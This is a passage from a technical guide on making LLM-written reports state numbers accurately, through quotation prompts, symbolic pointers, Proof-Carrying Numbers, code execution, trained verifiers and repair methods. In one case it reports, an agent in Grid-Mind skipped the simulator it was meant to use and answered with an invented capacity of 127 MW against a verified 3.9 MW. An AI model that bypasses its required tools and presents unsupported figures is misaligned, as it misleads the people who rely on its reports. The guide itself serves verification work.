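Model vendors often advise asking for word-for-word quotations before the answer. This is plausible because a copied sentence puts the relevant figure next to its label just before the model writes its answer, but the measured evidence is indirect. The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) shows how to word the request. It forbids paraphrase, asks for complete sentences or paragraphs, and allows an empty list if a document has nothing relevant. Allowing an empty list matters because a demand for a quotation can itself lead a model to return one even when nothing is relevant.

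Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to give quotations or paraphrases and a page number before its answer, but it still gave false answers for more than half of the groups that lacked the relevant page. They didn't test the prompt without that request, so the request may have helped somewhat. Allowing paraphrases also removed the main advantage of quotations, that a program can search for them in the source.

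The evidence for using quotations is better when models are checking citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) told models to look for the quoted wording on the cited page and not to accept a page just because its topic matched. On difficult examples from legal briefs, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 52% to 87%, but its false alarm rate rose from 16% to 31%.

No comparable before-and-after test has measured the effect of requiring a citation for every figure. Chaganti's agent was supposed to cite sources in every sentence but did so in fewer than half. The requirement is still worthwhile because citations show a checker where to look.

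The evidence for dropping demands for length and completeness is also indirect. Chaganti cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which longer answers were less accurate, and one by Yang and colleagues in which long summaries became less faithful towards the end. Neither study shows what happens when a user deletes "write 500 words" from a prompt, but the reasoning is strong. If a source supports four facts and the user asks for ten, the model has to repeat itself, ignore the request or invent six. A list of required figures is less risky if the model may enter "not stated".

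### Context-aware decoding

Anyone who runs an open model can also change how it picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which favours tokens that the source makes more likely. The model runs twice at each step, once with the source and once without it. Each run gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the method combines the two:

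adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with source − α × score without source

Software then turns the adjusted scores into probabilities as usual. The setting α controls the strength of the correction, and at zero the method has no effect.

Suppose a model's two candidates for the company's European revenue are 96, from the passage, and 110, from memory. With the passage, 96 scores 2.0 and 110 scores 2.2. Without it, 96 scores 0 and 110 scores 2.0. Ordinary decoding gives 96 a 45% chance. With α at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 3.0 for 96 and 2.3 for 110, which raises the chance of 96 to 67%.

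The method helped most with older models that had no training in following instructions. When Shi and colleagues replaced the answers in source documents with different ones, LLaMA 30B gave the document's version 10% of the time with ordinary decoding and 38% with the new method. Its score for factual consistency in news summaries rose from 77 to 88. FLAN-T5 11B, which had instruction training, improved only from 73% to 77% on the altered documents and fell from 86% to 83% on the unaltered ones. Current models also have instruction training, so they would probably gain less than LLaMA did.

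Running the model twice can nearly double the computation for each token, although the run without the source takes less computation when the source is long. The method also needs the scores for all possible tokens, which many commercial services don't provide. And it corrects only one cause of wrong figures, because it can favour $96 million over a remembered value but doesn't check which year that figure belongs to. Researchers are still refining the idea, for example in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

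### The company example before and after

The prompts and outputs below are illustrations, not the results of a test. The first prompt asks for completeness:

> Write a complete 100-word summary of the company's 2025 results. Cover revenue, growth, European revenue, remaining plants and operating margin.

It invites a summary such as this:

> Revenue rose 8.4% to $412 million in 2025. Europe took $96 million in 2024, 13 plants remain, and operating margin rose to 11.3%.

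The prompt demands a margin that the passage doesn't give, and a length that four short sentences can hardly fill. A better version removes both demands:

> Summarise the company's 2025 results using only the passage below. For revenue, growth, European revenue, remaining plants and operating margin, first copy the sentence that supports each figure, word for word. If there is none, write "not stated". Show any calculation. Then write the summary, as briefly as you like. Give the year for each amount, keep wording such as "managers said", and mention any missing figure.

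This prompt invites a list of evidence followed by a summary:

> - Revenue: "In 2025 the company's revenue was $412 million, up from $380 million in 2024."
> - Growth: same sentence, 412 ÷ 380 = 1.084
> - European revenue: "Its European division took $96 million in 2025."
> - Remaining plants: "The company closed two of its 15 plants." 15 − 2 = 13
> - Operating margin: not stated
>
> Revenue grew 8.4% to $412 million in 2025. The European division took $96 million that year. The company closed two of its 15 plants, leaving 13. Managers said margins improved, but the passage does not give the operating margin.

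A program can confirm that each quotation is in the passage and redo the two calculations. A person still has to compare the summary with the list, because a model can copy "2025" correctly and write "2024" a few lines later.

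## How to insert figures by reference instead of generating them

The improved prompt in the company example makes the model copy its evidence first, but the model still generates every digit of the summary. A stricter method has ordinary code supply the digits. Someone first stores the source's figures as named records. The model then writes a pointer to a record, such as `{{ revenue_2025 }}`, wherever a figure should go, and the code replaces it with the stored value.

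The code can't turn 412 into 421, but the model can still choose the wrong pointer, put the right pointer in a wrong sentence, or type a number without using a pointer.

### SymGen

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, call their version SymGen, short for symbolically grounded generation. With the company passage, it would work like this:

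1. The developer gives the model the data as named fields:

```
{"revenue_2025": 412, "revenue_2024": 380, "europe_2025": 96,
 "plants_before": 15, "plants_closed": 2}
```

2. The model writes a text with field names in double braces, a syntax from the templating language Jinja:

```
Revenue was ${{ revenue_2025 }} million in 2025.
```

3. A program replaces each pointer with its value and links the value to its field. A reader who hovers over "412" sees where it came from.

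If the model points to a field that doesn't exist, such as `operating_margin`, the program prints "undefined", so the gap is visible. If the model breaks the syntax badly enough, the program can't produce any text.

The researchers tried two ways of prompting. In the direct version, the model writes the template immediately. In the indirect version, it writes ordinary text first and then converts it into a template, which takes about twice as many tokens. Only GPT-4 could do this reliably.

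The models wrote short biographies of fictional people and summaries of basketball games, with one or two examples in the prompt. The quality of the writing was tested with BLEU, a score for how closely a text's wording matches a reference text.

| Task and model | Ordinary writing | Direct SymGen | Indirect SymGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-4 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 32.4 | – |
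| Basketball, GPT-4 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Basketball, GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 9.1 | – |

Pointers did no harm in the biographies but lowered the scores for basketball, where each game has far more fields. BLEU doesn't measure whether the figures are right. In each of these tests, at most 4% of the texts contained a pointer that the program couldn't fill.

Three of the researchers checked the pointers in 20 basketball summaries from each model and judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct in context. Searching the data for each value after the model had written the text found the right field only 35% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4, because many players share the same numbers. Even at 99.5% accuracy, a report with 60 pointers would have about a one in four chance of containing a wrong one if errors were independent.

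Pointers should also stop a model's memory from overriding the source, but the evidence for this is weak. Researchers had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of 167 famous scientists, including versions with altered facts, and tested how many facts could be recovered from the text. Without examples in the prompt, 72% of facts could be recovered when the model used pointers and 69% when it didn't. With two examples, both figures were about 79%. The texts with pointers left out slightly more facts, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

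The researchers also tested whether the links help people check a text. They made faulty copies of five correct summaries by replacing one pointer with another whose value differed by no more than two. Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without. With links, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at spotting errors. The planted errors were misattributed figures, which pointers can't prevent.

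### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio designed Proof-Carrying Numbers at the World Bank for systems that answer questions from statistical databases. Unlike in SymGen, the model writes the number itself, but it attaches a pointer to a database record. Before displaying the number, software compares it with that record.

Each record, which Solatorio calls a claim, has the form

c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

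where v\* is the value, u is the unit and m holds details such as the version of the dataset. One record might have the ID "clm_7ef6" and give GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7%. The prompt tells the model to put every figure inside a tag with the record's ID:

```
Growth was <claim id="clm_7ef6">5.7</claim>% in 2024.
```

The software then compares the number in the tag, v̂, with v\*. The developer or data provider chooses which of four matching rules to allow:

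- **Exact:** v̂ = v\*.
- **Rounded:** round_d(v̂) = round_d(v\*), where d is the number of decimal places.
- **Alias:** v̂ × s = v\* for some scale s on an approved list. For example, 412 matches 412,000,000 if the list includes a million.
- **Tolerance:** |v̂ − v\*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v\*|), and the text includes a word such as "about". Here δ is an absolute margin and ρ a relative one. If ρ is 5% and δ is small, "about $400 million" passes for $412 million, but "$400 million" doesn't.

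A tagged number that passes the check gets a mark that shows its source. A tagged number that fails gets a warning, and an untagged number gets no mark. Readers should treat numbers with a warning or no mark as unverified.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412%. The model reasonably wrote 5.69%, but the exact rule produced a warning. Rounding to whole numbers, on the other hand, lets 6% stand for 5.7%. Because the formula also rounds the number the model wrote, 6.4% would pass too. It would be safer to compare v̂ itself with round_d(v\*) and to require one decimal place. The alias formula has a similar weakness, because it doesn't check that the scale matches the word in the text. If thousands and millions are both on the list, "$412 thousand" could pass for $412 million unless the software also reads the unit.

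Solatorio proves several theorems about the system:

- Every number marked as verified matches a record under the chosen rules.
- Every tagged number that matches its record gets the mark.
- Any number with no tag, an unknown ID or a failed match stays unverified.
- Stricter rules never add to the set of verified numbers.
- A model can't fake the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display software decides where marks go.

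These results follow almost directly from how the software works. They don't prove that the model chose the right record or that the sentence around the number is true.

They also don't show how often a model will use the tags. Solatorio reports no trial that measured this, only that early experiments suggest models can use them with "reasonable recall".

Untagged figures are a risk. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses new connections to a power grid and is supposed to get its figures from a simulator. When asked about capacity, DeepSeek-R1 skipped the simulator and answered "approximately 127 MW", although the verified limit was 3.9 MW. Solatorio's system would show that figure without a mark, and the reader would have to notice that the mark was missing. A developer could instead block any text with digits outside a tag. That would catch the 127 MW, but not "thirteen plants"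 or "revenue doubled".

### Having code do the calculation

Solatorio leaves derived figures to future work. The usual method is to have the model write a short program and let a computer run it. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) compared this with having the model work through the calculation in words. Writing programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 58% to 74% on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The researchers attribute much of the gain on such questions to avoiding the models' mistakes with large numbers.

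SymGen's templates can also contain calculations. On 200 school maths problems that included numbers of up to seven digits, GPT-4 solved 64% by reasoning in words, 75% with SymGen and 80% by writing a full program.

Later financial studies show where code helps. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 13 models. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 14 financial measures from 95 annual reports of Chinese liquor companies. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) used 250 questions that each needed a known financial formula.

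| Study | Model | Task | In words | With code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Hard questions | 66% | 84% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Easy questions | 87% | 88% |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Hard questions | 83% | 85% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Calculations across two statements | 29% | 43% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Copying a printed figure | 93% | 68% |
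| Ko and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Formula questions | 78% | 91% |

Code helped most with difficult calculations. It added little on easy questions, or for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons at length before answering. It made the smaller Qwen model much worse at copying a figure. A sensible system would therefore use a pointer for a figure printed in the source and code only for one that has to be calculated.

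Running code ensures that the arithmetic is correct, but the model can still choose the wrong formula or inputs. If it divides by the wrong year's revenue when calculating the company's growth, the program will run without an error and return 7.8%. Tang and colleagues examined 80 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong with code. It had extracted a wrong number in seven, used the wrong formula in 21 and misunderstood the problem in 20. The other 32 were calculation errors, which include mistakes with units, percentages and rounding. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 100 FinQA errors. Wrong facts accounted for 9% and faulty reference answers for 7%. The rest were errors of logic, such as giving a signed difference when the question called for its absolute value.

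Wrong inputs may be more common with full annual reports, because FinQA supplies only short, selected extracts.

The model can also miscopy an input. In the program `(412 / 380 - 1) * 100`, the model generated the digits, while `(revenue_2025 / revenue_2024 - 1) * 100` looks up the values by name. The second form is safer, especially for long lists. In tests by Haque and colleagues, models often failed to copy such lists into code. They likewise recommend that the model plan the work and ordinary software handle the exact data.

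A program can also return a number when the question doesn't justify one. Ko and colleagues gave 80 faulty questions to a system that retrieved formulas and wrote code, and it returned a number for 49% of them. The rate was 10% for questions with a missing input, 90% for those with an implausible value, and 95% for those with an unresolved ambiguity. In one case, an altered share price led it to report a weekly gain of 6,500%.

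Five people with financial training also labeled 80 other questions. For 46 of these, the right response was to ask for information, seek clarification or decline. The system with code gave a number for 26 of the 46, compared with 10 for the same model working in words. The retrieved formulas may have contributed to the difference, so the code didn't necessarily cause it.

VerifiQuant attaches a list of required inputs, plausible ranges and possible ambiguities to each formula, and its software stops the calculation if a check fails. VerifiQuant returned a number for 10% of the faulty questions, compared with 28% when the prompt only described the types of check. But it was less accurate on the 250 valid questions, at 81% compared with 97% for the system that retrieved formulas and wrote code without checks. The range checks also miss wrong inputs that look plausible, such as revenue from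 the wrong year.

### The company example with pointers

Suppose a system combines these methods. It marks printed figures as Solatorio proposes and runs code for derived figures, showing the reader each calculation.

| Claim | Pointer or calculation | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue was $412 million | `revenue_2025` | Verified |
| 2. It grew 8.4% | `(revenue_2025 / revenue_2024 - 1) * 100` | 8.4%, with the calculation |
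| 3. Europe took $96 million in 2024 | `europe_2025` | Verified, although the year is wrong |
| 4. 13 plants remain | `plants_before - plants_closed` | 13, with the calculation |
| 5. Operating margin rose to 11.3% | None available | Unverified |

Claim 5 can't get a verified mark, because no record contains an operating margin. If the model invents an ID, the software won't find it. If the model uses another record's ID, the values won't match. If it types the figure without a tag, the figure gets no mark.

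Claim 3 does get the mark, because the pointer leads to the correct record and the figure in both the record and the sentence is 96. But the software never compares the year in the record with the year in the sentence, so it presents a misattributed figure as verified. This makes the error more dangerous, because readers have less reason to check a marked figure.

One remedy is to store the year with the value and have the model insert a reference to both, so that the sentence would read "$96 million in 2025". The model could still type "2024" itself, so it is safer to have code write the whole phrase.

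### Fixing the claim before the model writes

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) take this approach further in *Provenance Before Prose* with a method called claim-locked reporting. For each statistical result, software records the source, the numbers, the direction (such as an increase or decrease) and how strongly the report may state it. Code prints those details, and the model writes only the connecting sentences.

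They tested the method on 200 clinical trial results and compared it with free writing and with a template whose slots the model filled. Two models each ran twice on every result, producing 800 reports per method. The table shows how many reports contained an unsupported result. It also shows how many reports with a clear direction reversed it, based on a sample of 120 reports per method.

| Method | Unsupported result | Reversed direction |
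|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 5.9% | 12.0% |
| Template filled by the model | 2.5% | 14.3% |
| Locked claims | 0% | 0% |

The template reduced unsupported results but not reversals. The model chose the values for the slots instead of pointing to fields, so this isn't a test of SymGen. The zeros for locked claims are unsurprising because code printed numbers and directions that were already correct in the records. The experiment shows the benefit of not letting the model choose numbers and directions, but it doesn't show how reliably software could build such records from ordinary documents.

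Locking the claim can also prevent a correct number from being used misleadingly. In one brain-imaging dataset, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only eight still differed after adjustment for body mass index. A report could quote 10,041 accurately but wrongly present it as an effect of obesity separate from body mass index. The locked record keeps both numbers together and includes a rule against that interpretation.

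The method was also faster than free writing in a test on brain-imaging reports, taking 77 seconds to generate a typical report instead of 112, and it used fewer tokens. However, someone has to define the types of claim and the permitted wording for each subject. That effort makes more sense for a monthly report in a fixed format than for a single question.

### When the source is ordinary prose

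All these methods need structured data. Spreadsheets and statistical databases are already structured, but the company passage isn't, so a person or a model has to extract records from it first. An extraction error can pass every later check. If the extracted record dates Europe's $96 million to 2024, claim 3 will look correct in every detail, including the year.

It helps to store the original sentence with each record. A program can check that the number appears in the sentence, and a person can check the label, year and unit. This takes time, but a team that writes many reports from the same data needs to do it only once.

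Software can insert quotations by pointer without extracting any figures. It numbers the sentences in the source, the model writes the number of the one it wants, and the software inserts that sentence word for word. The model can't change the wording, but it can still choose an irrelevant sentence or one that misleads out of context. SymGen's high pointer accuracy was measured on data fields, so it may not apply to choosing sentences.

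In the company example, a pointer to the second sentence would insert "Its European division took $96 million in 2025." This would keep the figure with its correct year, and nobody would have to build a table.

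## How to check and repair a draft

Pointers and locked claims have to be in place before the model writes. In many existing drafts, the model typed every digit as ordinary text, so someone has to check the figures afterwards. This work has four stages: extracting each figure with its context, finding the passages that might support it, checking it against them, and then deleting it, correcting it or passing it to a person.

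### Extracting the figures and finding their passages

Each entry in the list of figures needs the value, unit, entity, measure, period and location in the draft. If extraction misses a figure, no later step will check it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in scientific papers. To reduce the risk of missing a figure, two models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, read each paper independently. Both list the numerical statements that a program can test, with their locations. Ordinary code then runs one of eleven fixed checks on each statement, such as whether a table row adds up to its printed total or whether the abstract agrees with the body. Finally, GPT-5.5 rereads the whole paper for errors that both models missed.

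These checks compare a document with itself. They would catch a wrong total in a draft, but the made-up company's 11.3% margin would pass because it conflicts with nothing else in the summary. They are still worth running first, since they need no sources.

The second stage can be simple. If the source fits in the prompt, the checker can read all of it instead of searching. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), extra steps for planning and controlling the search took two to nine times as many model calls without improving accuracy. Of 62 errors on claims that had evidence, 56 occurred when the checker already had all of it. But on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, only 20 errors occurred with complete evidence. The evidence was missing from the collection for 37 others, and the search failed to find it for 28. Saving the retrieved passages with each verdict shows which problem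 a checker has.

### How small trained verifiers work

A long report can need dozens of checks, which is expensive with a large model. Developers have therefore trained small verifiers to score how well a source supports a claim.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trained a verifier on examples written by GPT-4. The researchers split a claim into single facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined. For the company's 8.4% growth, one sentence might give the 2025 revenue and the other the 2024 revenue. GPT-4 then turned all the sentences into a document and wrote a second version that left one out. Without the 2024 figure, the document still discusses revenue but no longer supports the claim. Training on such pairs teaches the verifier to look for every fact the claim depends on.

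The best version has 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) was 74.7% across ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small verifier and $107 with GPT-4. Both models are now old, and 75% is a modest score when guessing would get 50%. Splitting sentences into single facts before checking them didn't consistently improve accuracy, but it is still useful for numbers because it shows which one failed the check.

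HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, scores a response by the probability that it is consistent with the source. In an example from *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), the source is "I am in the United States", the response is "I am in California", and the score is 0.3. Vectara reports that its newer version, HHEM-2.3, beat the open version 2.1 on every measure in the company's own comparison.

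Kovács and Recski (2025) trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth to label each token of an answer as supported or unsupported, so it can locate the faulty words. In one RAGTruth answer, the third quartile splits off "the highest 75%" of the data, but in the source it splits off the lowest 75% or the highest 25%. Ideally, the detector would highlight only the wrong phrase.

The table shows how well the detector did. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and recall is the share of errors it catches.

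| RAGTruth task | Faulty answers: precision | Faulty answers: recall | Faulty text: precision | Faulty text: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from data | 90% | 87% | 65% | 56% |
| Answering questions | 66% | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| Summarising news | 64% | 56% | 60% | 35% |
| All | 80% | 78% | 65% | 54% |

LettuceDetect can process 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics card, but when checking summaries, it missed 44% of the faulty ones and about two-thirds of the unsupported text.

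Verifiers can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two of them on a legal chatbot's answers. LettuceDetect caught 97% of the errors, but only 31% of its warnings were right. HHEM-2.1 caught 98%, and 28% of its warnings were right. The chatbot often made suggestions or asked questions, and the verifiers flagged these as unsupported claims. Submitting only claims that contain figures should avoid some of those false alarms.

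Small verifiers often make mistakes on the same details that make figures hard to check. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter verifier and sorted its errors. It accepted claims because they shared words with the source, so it could accept the invented operating margin. It also confused dates, so it could accept the European revenue with the wrong year. On mathematical claims, it sometimes interpreted the problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong.

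### Results on numbers and units

None of the scores above is for figures alone. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested verifiers on numbers and units directly. The test has 1,500 pairs, each with a sentence from a scientific paper and a summary of it, and the verifier has to choose one of five labels:

- *Correct*: the summary matches the source, even if it uses a different unit for the same quantity.
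- *Unit error*: the unit measures something else, such as mg/mL in place of nM.
- *Scale error*: the value is wrong by a factor of at least ten, such as 9.2% for 92%.
- *Relation error*: the summary reverses a comparison, gives a value to the wrong thing or changes it by less than a factor of ten.
- *Unsupported*: the summary adds a claim, such as "the highest ever reported".

The F1 scores in the table combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how often a verifier accepted a correct conversion, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C.

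| Verifier | F1, all labels | F1, relation errors | Conversions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.96 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.91 | 0.88 | 83% |
| Small model trained on the task | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Same model, with conversions added to its training | 0.90 | 0.89 | 98% |
| Program with fixed rules | 0.54 | 0.36 | 48% |

The small model has 400 million parameters and trains in a few minutes on one graphics card. It nearly matched DeepSeek V4-Flash overall but rejected 115 of 181 correct conversions, usually labeling them scale errors. Adding about 155 converted examples to its training fixed nearly all of these mistakes. The 98% result may not hold for other conversions, because the training examples and the test used the same conversion rules. A useful test before relying on a small verifier for financial reports is whether it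 accepts "$0.412 billion" for "$412 million".

Zhang also reports that MiniCheck and five other ready-made verifiers scored zero on scale errors. The scores don't support Zhang's conclusion that these verifiers can't detect a wrong magnitude. The verifiers only classify whether a claim has support, so Zhang used a fixed rule to turn each rejection into one of the five labels. Because that rule could never produce the label "scale error", even a verifier that correctly rejected every summary with a scale error would have scored zero.

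The large models' results are encouraging for misattributed figures, which count as relation errors here. But a language model wrote the faulty summaries, and every pair included the right source sentence. A checker that has to find the passage in a long document will probably do worse.

### Measuring dependence and matching entities

Another way to check a sentence is to measure how much it depends on the source. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, makes the same comparison as context-aware decoding, with and without the source, but on a finished draft. The sentence's score is the average over its tokens of

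log p(token, with source) − log p(token, without source)

A low score means the source made little difference, so the method flags the sentence. Suppose the company passage raises the probability of "96" from 1% to 90%. That token contributes log 90, or 4.5, to the score. If the passage raises the probability of the "11" in "11.3%" only from 2% to 3%, that token contributes 0.4.

The next table compares methods on RAGTruth by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

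| Method | AUC | Billions of operations per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.717 | 429 |
| Dependence with a trained classifier, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.773 | 17,897 |
| MiniCheck, reading the whole source | 0.831 | 717 |
| Model judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 20,376 |

The dependence check that needs the least computation uses about a forty-seventh as much as the judge. MiniCheck uses less than twice as much as that check and is far more accurate, so it is usually the better choice. Measuring dependence makes most sense where no trained verifier suits the language or subject. It also identifies the passage that affected a sentence most. For 120 sentences known to be supported, three annotators judged that this passage gave at least partial support in 82.5% of cases. Bouke recommends using the method to decide what to review first, and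 advises against using it to block text automatically.

A claim can depend heavily on a source that doesn't support it. For example, "Europe took $96 million in 2024" depends heavily on the company passage even though the year is wrong. A correct figure that the model also remembers may hardly depend on the source, which probably explains why the AUC fell to 0.634 on a set of short factual questions. The method detected contradictions about as well as baseless additions (0.777 and 0.770), but neither result is specific to figures.

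Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check names, numbers and noun phrases separately. Their method finds the best passage for each one and combines three scores, for matching text, similar meaning and matching numbers. For a number, the third score makes up half the total. It is

|N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|

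where N(s) is the set of numbers in the item and N(e) the set in the passage. For "$96 million" and the sentence about Europe, the sets are {96} and {96, 2025}, so the score is 1/2 whichever year the draft gives. A separate rule has to catch the wrong year. The method also repeats the scoring after small changes, such as removing the best passage, to expose accidental matches. That could penalise a correct figure that the source states only once.

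Jia and colleagues used these scores to mark unsupported items in training examples, then fine-tuned models to add the marks themselves. In one case, the source gave Masherbrum's height as 7,821 m and Khunyang Chhish's as 7,823 m. An answer quoted both heights correctly but called Masherbrum the taller mountain. The fine-tuned model marked "Masherbrum" and "7821 m". It found the faulty comparison, but deleting the marked items would have removed a correct height.

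On RAGTruth, these models reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.88 for whole answers and 0.77 to 0.78 for single items. Bouke's method reached 0.81 for whole answers when it judged each answer by its most suspicious sentence. These scores aren't directly comparable because the samples and models differed. Neither study gives a separate score for numbers.

### Checking financial answers against company filings

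Figures are easier to check when the source labels them. American companies tag the figures in their annual reports in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which records what each figure measures, its period and its unit. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use these tags to check a model's answers to financial questions:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes a measure, a period, a unit and a calculation.
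2. Software looks for each input among the tagged figures. The measure, period and unit must all match, and the value comes from the filing.
3. The software takes the formula from the question, the filing or a registry of standard definitions, so the answer being checked has no influence on it.
4. Z3, a program that tests whether mathematical statements can all be true together, compares the result with the model's answer.

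An answer passes if it differs from the calculated result by at most half a unit in the last place that the filing reports. For example, Apple's operating expenses in its 2025 financial year were $34,550 million for research and development plus $27,601 million for selling and administration, or $62,151 million in total. An answer of $62,152 million would fail. If the software can't find an input or a formula, it abstains.

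This fixes a weakness of Solatorio's scheme, which could mark a number as verified even if the draft gave the wrong year for it. For "Europe took $96 million in 2024", VeriFin would search for European revenue tagged 2024, find none and abstain.

VeriFin accepted no wrong answers in 18 tests covering six models and three datasets. The table compares it with a model judge on four of those tests.

| Answers from | Dataset (questions) | Judge: wrong answers accepted | VeriFin: wrong answers accepted | VeriFin: correct answers rejected | VeriFin: abstained |
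|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 87 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | 0 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 0 | 6 | 20 |

In the first test, VeriFin also accepted more correct answers than the judge (304 versus 166), so its advantage didn't come only from being stricter. On GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions, however, there was almost no room to improve on the judge.

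Some of the zeros are weak evidence. VeriFin accepted only ten of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on FinanceBench. All ten were correct, but the true precision could be as low as 69%. Hall and colleagues also built XBRLFiling from the same tagged calculations that VeriFin uses, which gives VeriFin an advantage there. VeriFin wrongly rejected some answers because it checked the wrong thing. In one case, it compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. The solver's arithmetic is exact, but a language model still helps decide what it calculates.

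### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

After finding an unsupported claim, you still have to decide what to do with it. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three options in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. Human annotators had marked unsupported content in 740 of those and none in the other 176. A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and a verifier based on Qwen2.5-32B selected 3,014 of them for repair.

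- *Deletion* removed every selected claim.
- *Replacement* tried to substitute the closest text from the source, and deleted the claim if that failed.
- *Rewriting* had a smaller model reword the claim. If that failed, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

The system rejected any new wording that contained a number, date or name missing from the source, and reran the verifier on the wording. Three model judges then labelled each answer by whether it contained unsupported content.

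| Version | Claims kept | Unsupported, by Qwen | Unsupported, by Llama | Unsupported, by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion reduced the share of answers with unsupported content more than rewriting did, but it kept only 64% of the text, compared with 80% for rewriting. With Qwen as the judge, the share fell by 39 percentage points after deletion and 28 after rewriting. The drops were 26 and 21 points with Llama as the judge, and 4 and 1.5 points with Gemma.

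Deletion can remove good information along with bad. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Replacement also kept the prison term, but in a restaurant review it replaced a claim about the ambiance with a complaint about the menu.

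The verifier also flagged many supported claims. Among the claims that could be matched to human annotations, it caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. Deletion removed about a quarter of the text in those answers, and rewriting removed a tenth.

The judges' results differ so much because the judges apply different standards for a clean answer. A judge fails an answer if it flags even one phrase. Of the 176 answers that people had marked as clean, Qwen passed 26%, Llama 22% and Gemma only 2%. A judge that fails nearly everything can't show much improvement, so Gemma's 1.5-point improvement is little evidence that rewriting doesn't work.

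The 28-point improvement in Qwen's grades isn't a reliable measure of success either. Before any repair, Qwen failed 74% of the answers in which annotators had found no errors. It failed only 65% of all the rewritten answers, though most of those had started with a real error. Some of the improvement must therefore come from removing material that Qwen rejected but people had accepted. The annotators may have missed some errors, but the study can't show how many. The study supports the ranking of the three methods much better than any of the percentages, and it did not test which version readers would prefer.

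For figures, choosing the repair by type of error works better than applying one rule to every claim. A misattributed or miscalculated figure usually has a correct version in the source, so "Europe took $96 million in 2024" can be repaired by changing the year. A fabricated figure, such as the 11.3% margin, has no correct version to substitute. Deleting it is safe, but if readers expect a margin, saying that the source doesn't give one is more informative. If the checker can't identify the type of error, a person should decide.

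When a model makes the correction, the prompt should specify exactly what failed. When Hall and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B only a general request to try again, it corrected 6.5% of the wrong answers that VeriFin had rejected on XBRLFiling. When they also told it which values and calculation conflicted, it corrected 46% on the first attempt. They scored the two conditions on different sets of answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A corrected figure should also be checked again, since the model could introduce a new error.

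### What a person should check first

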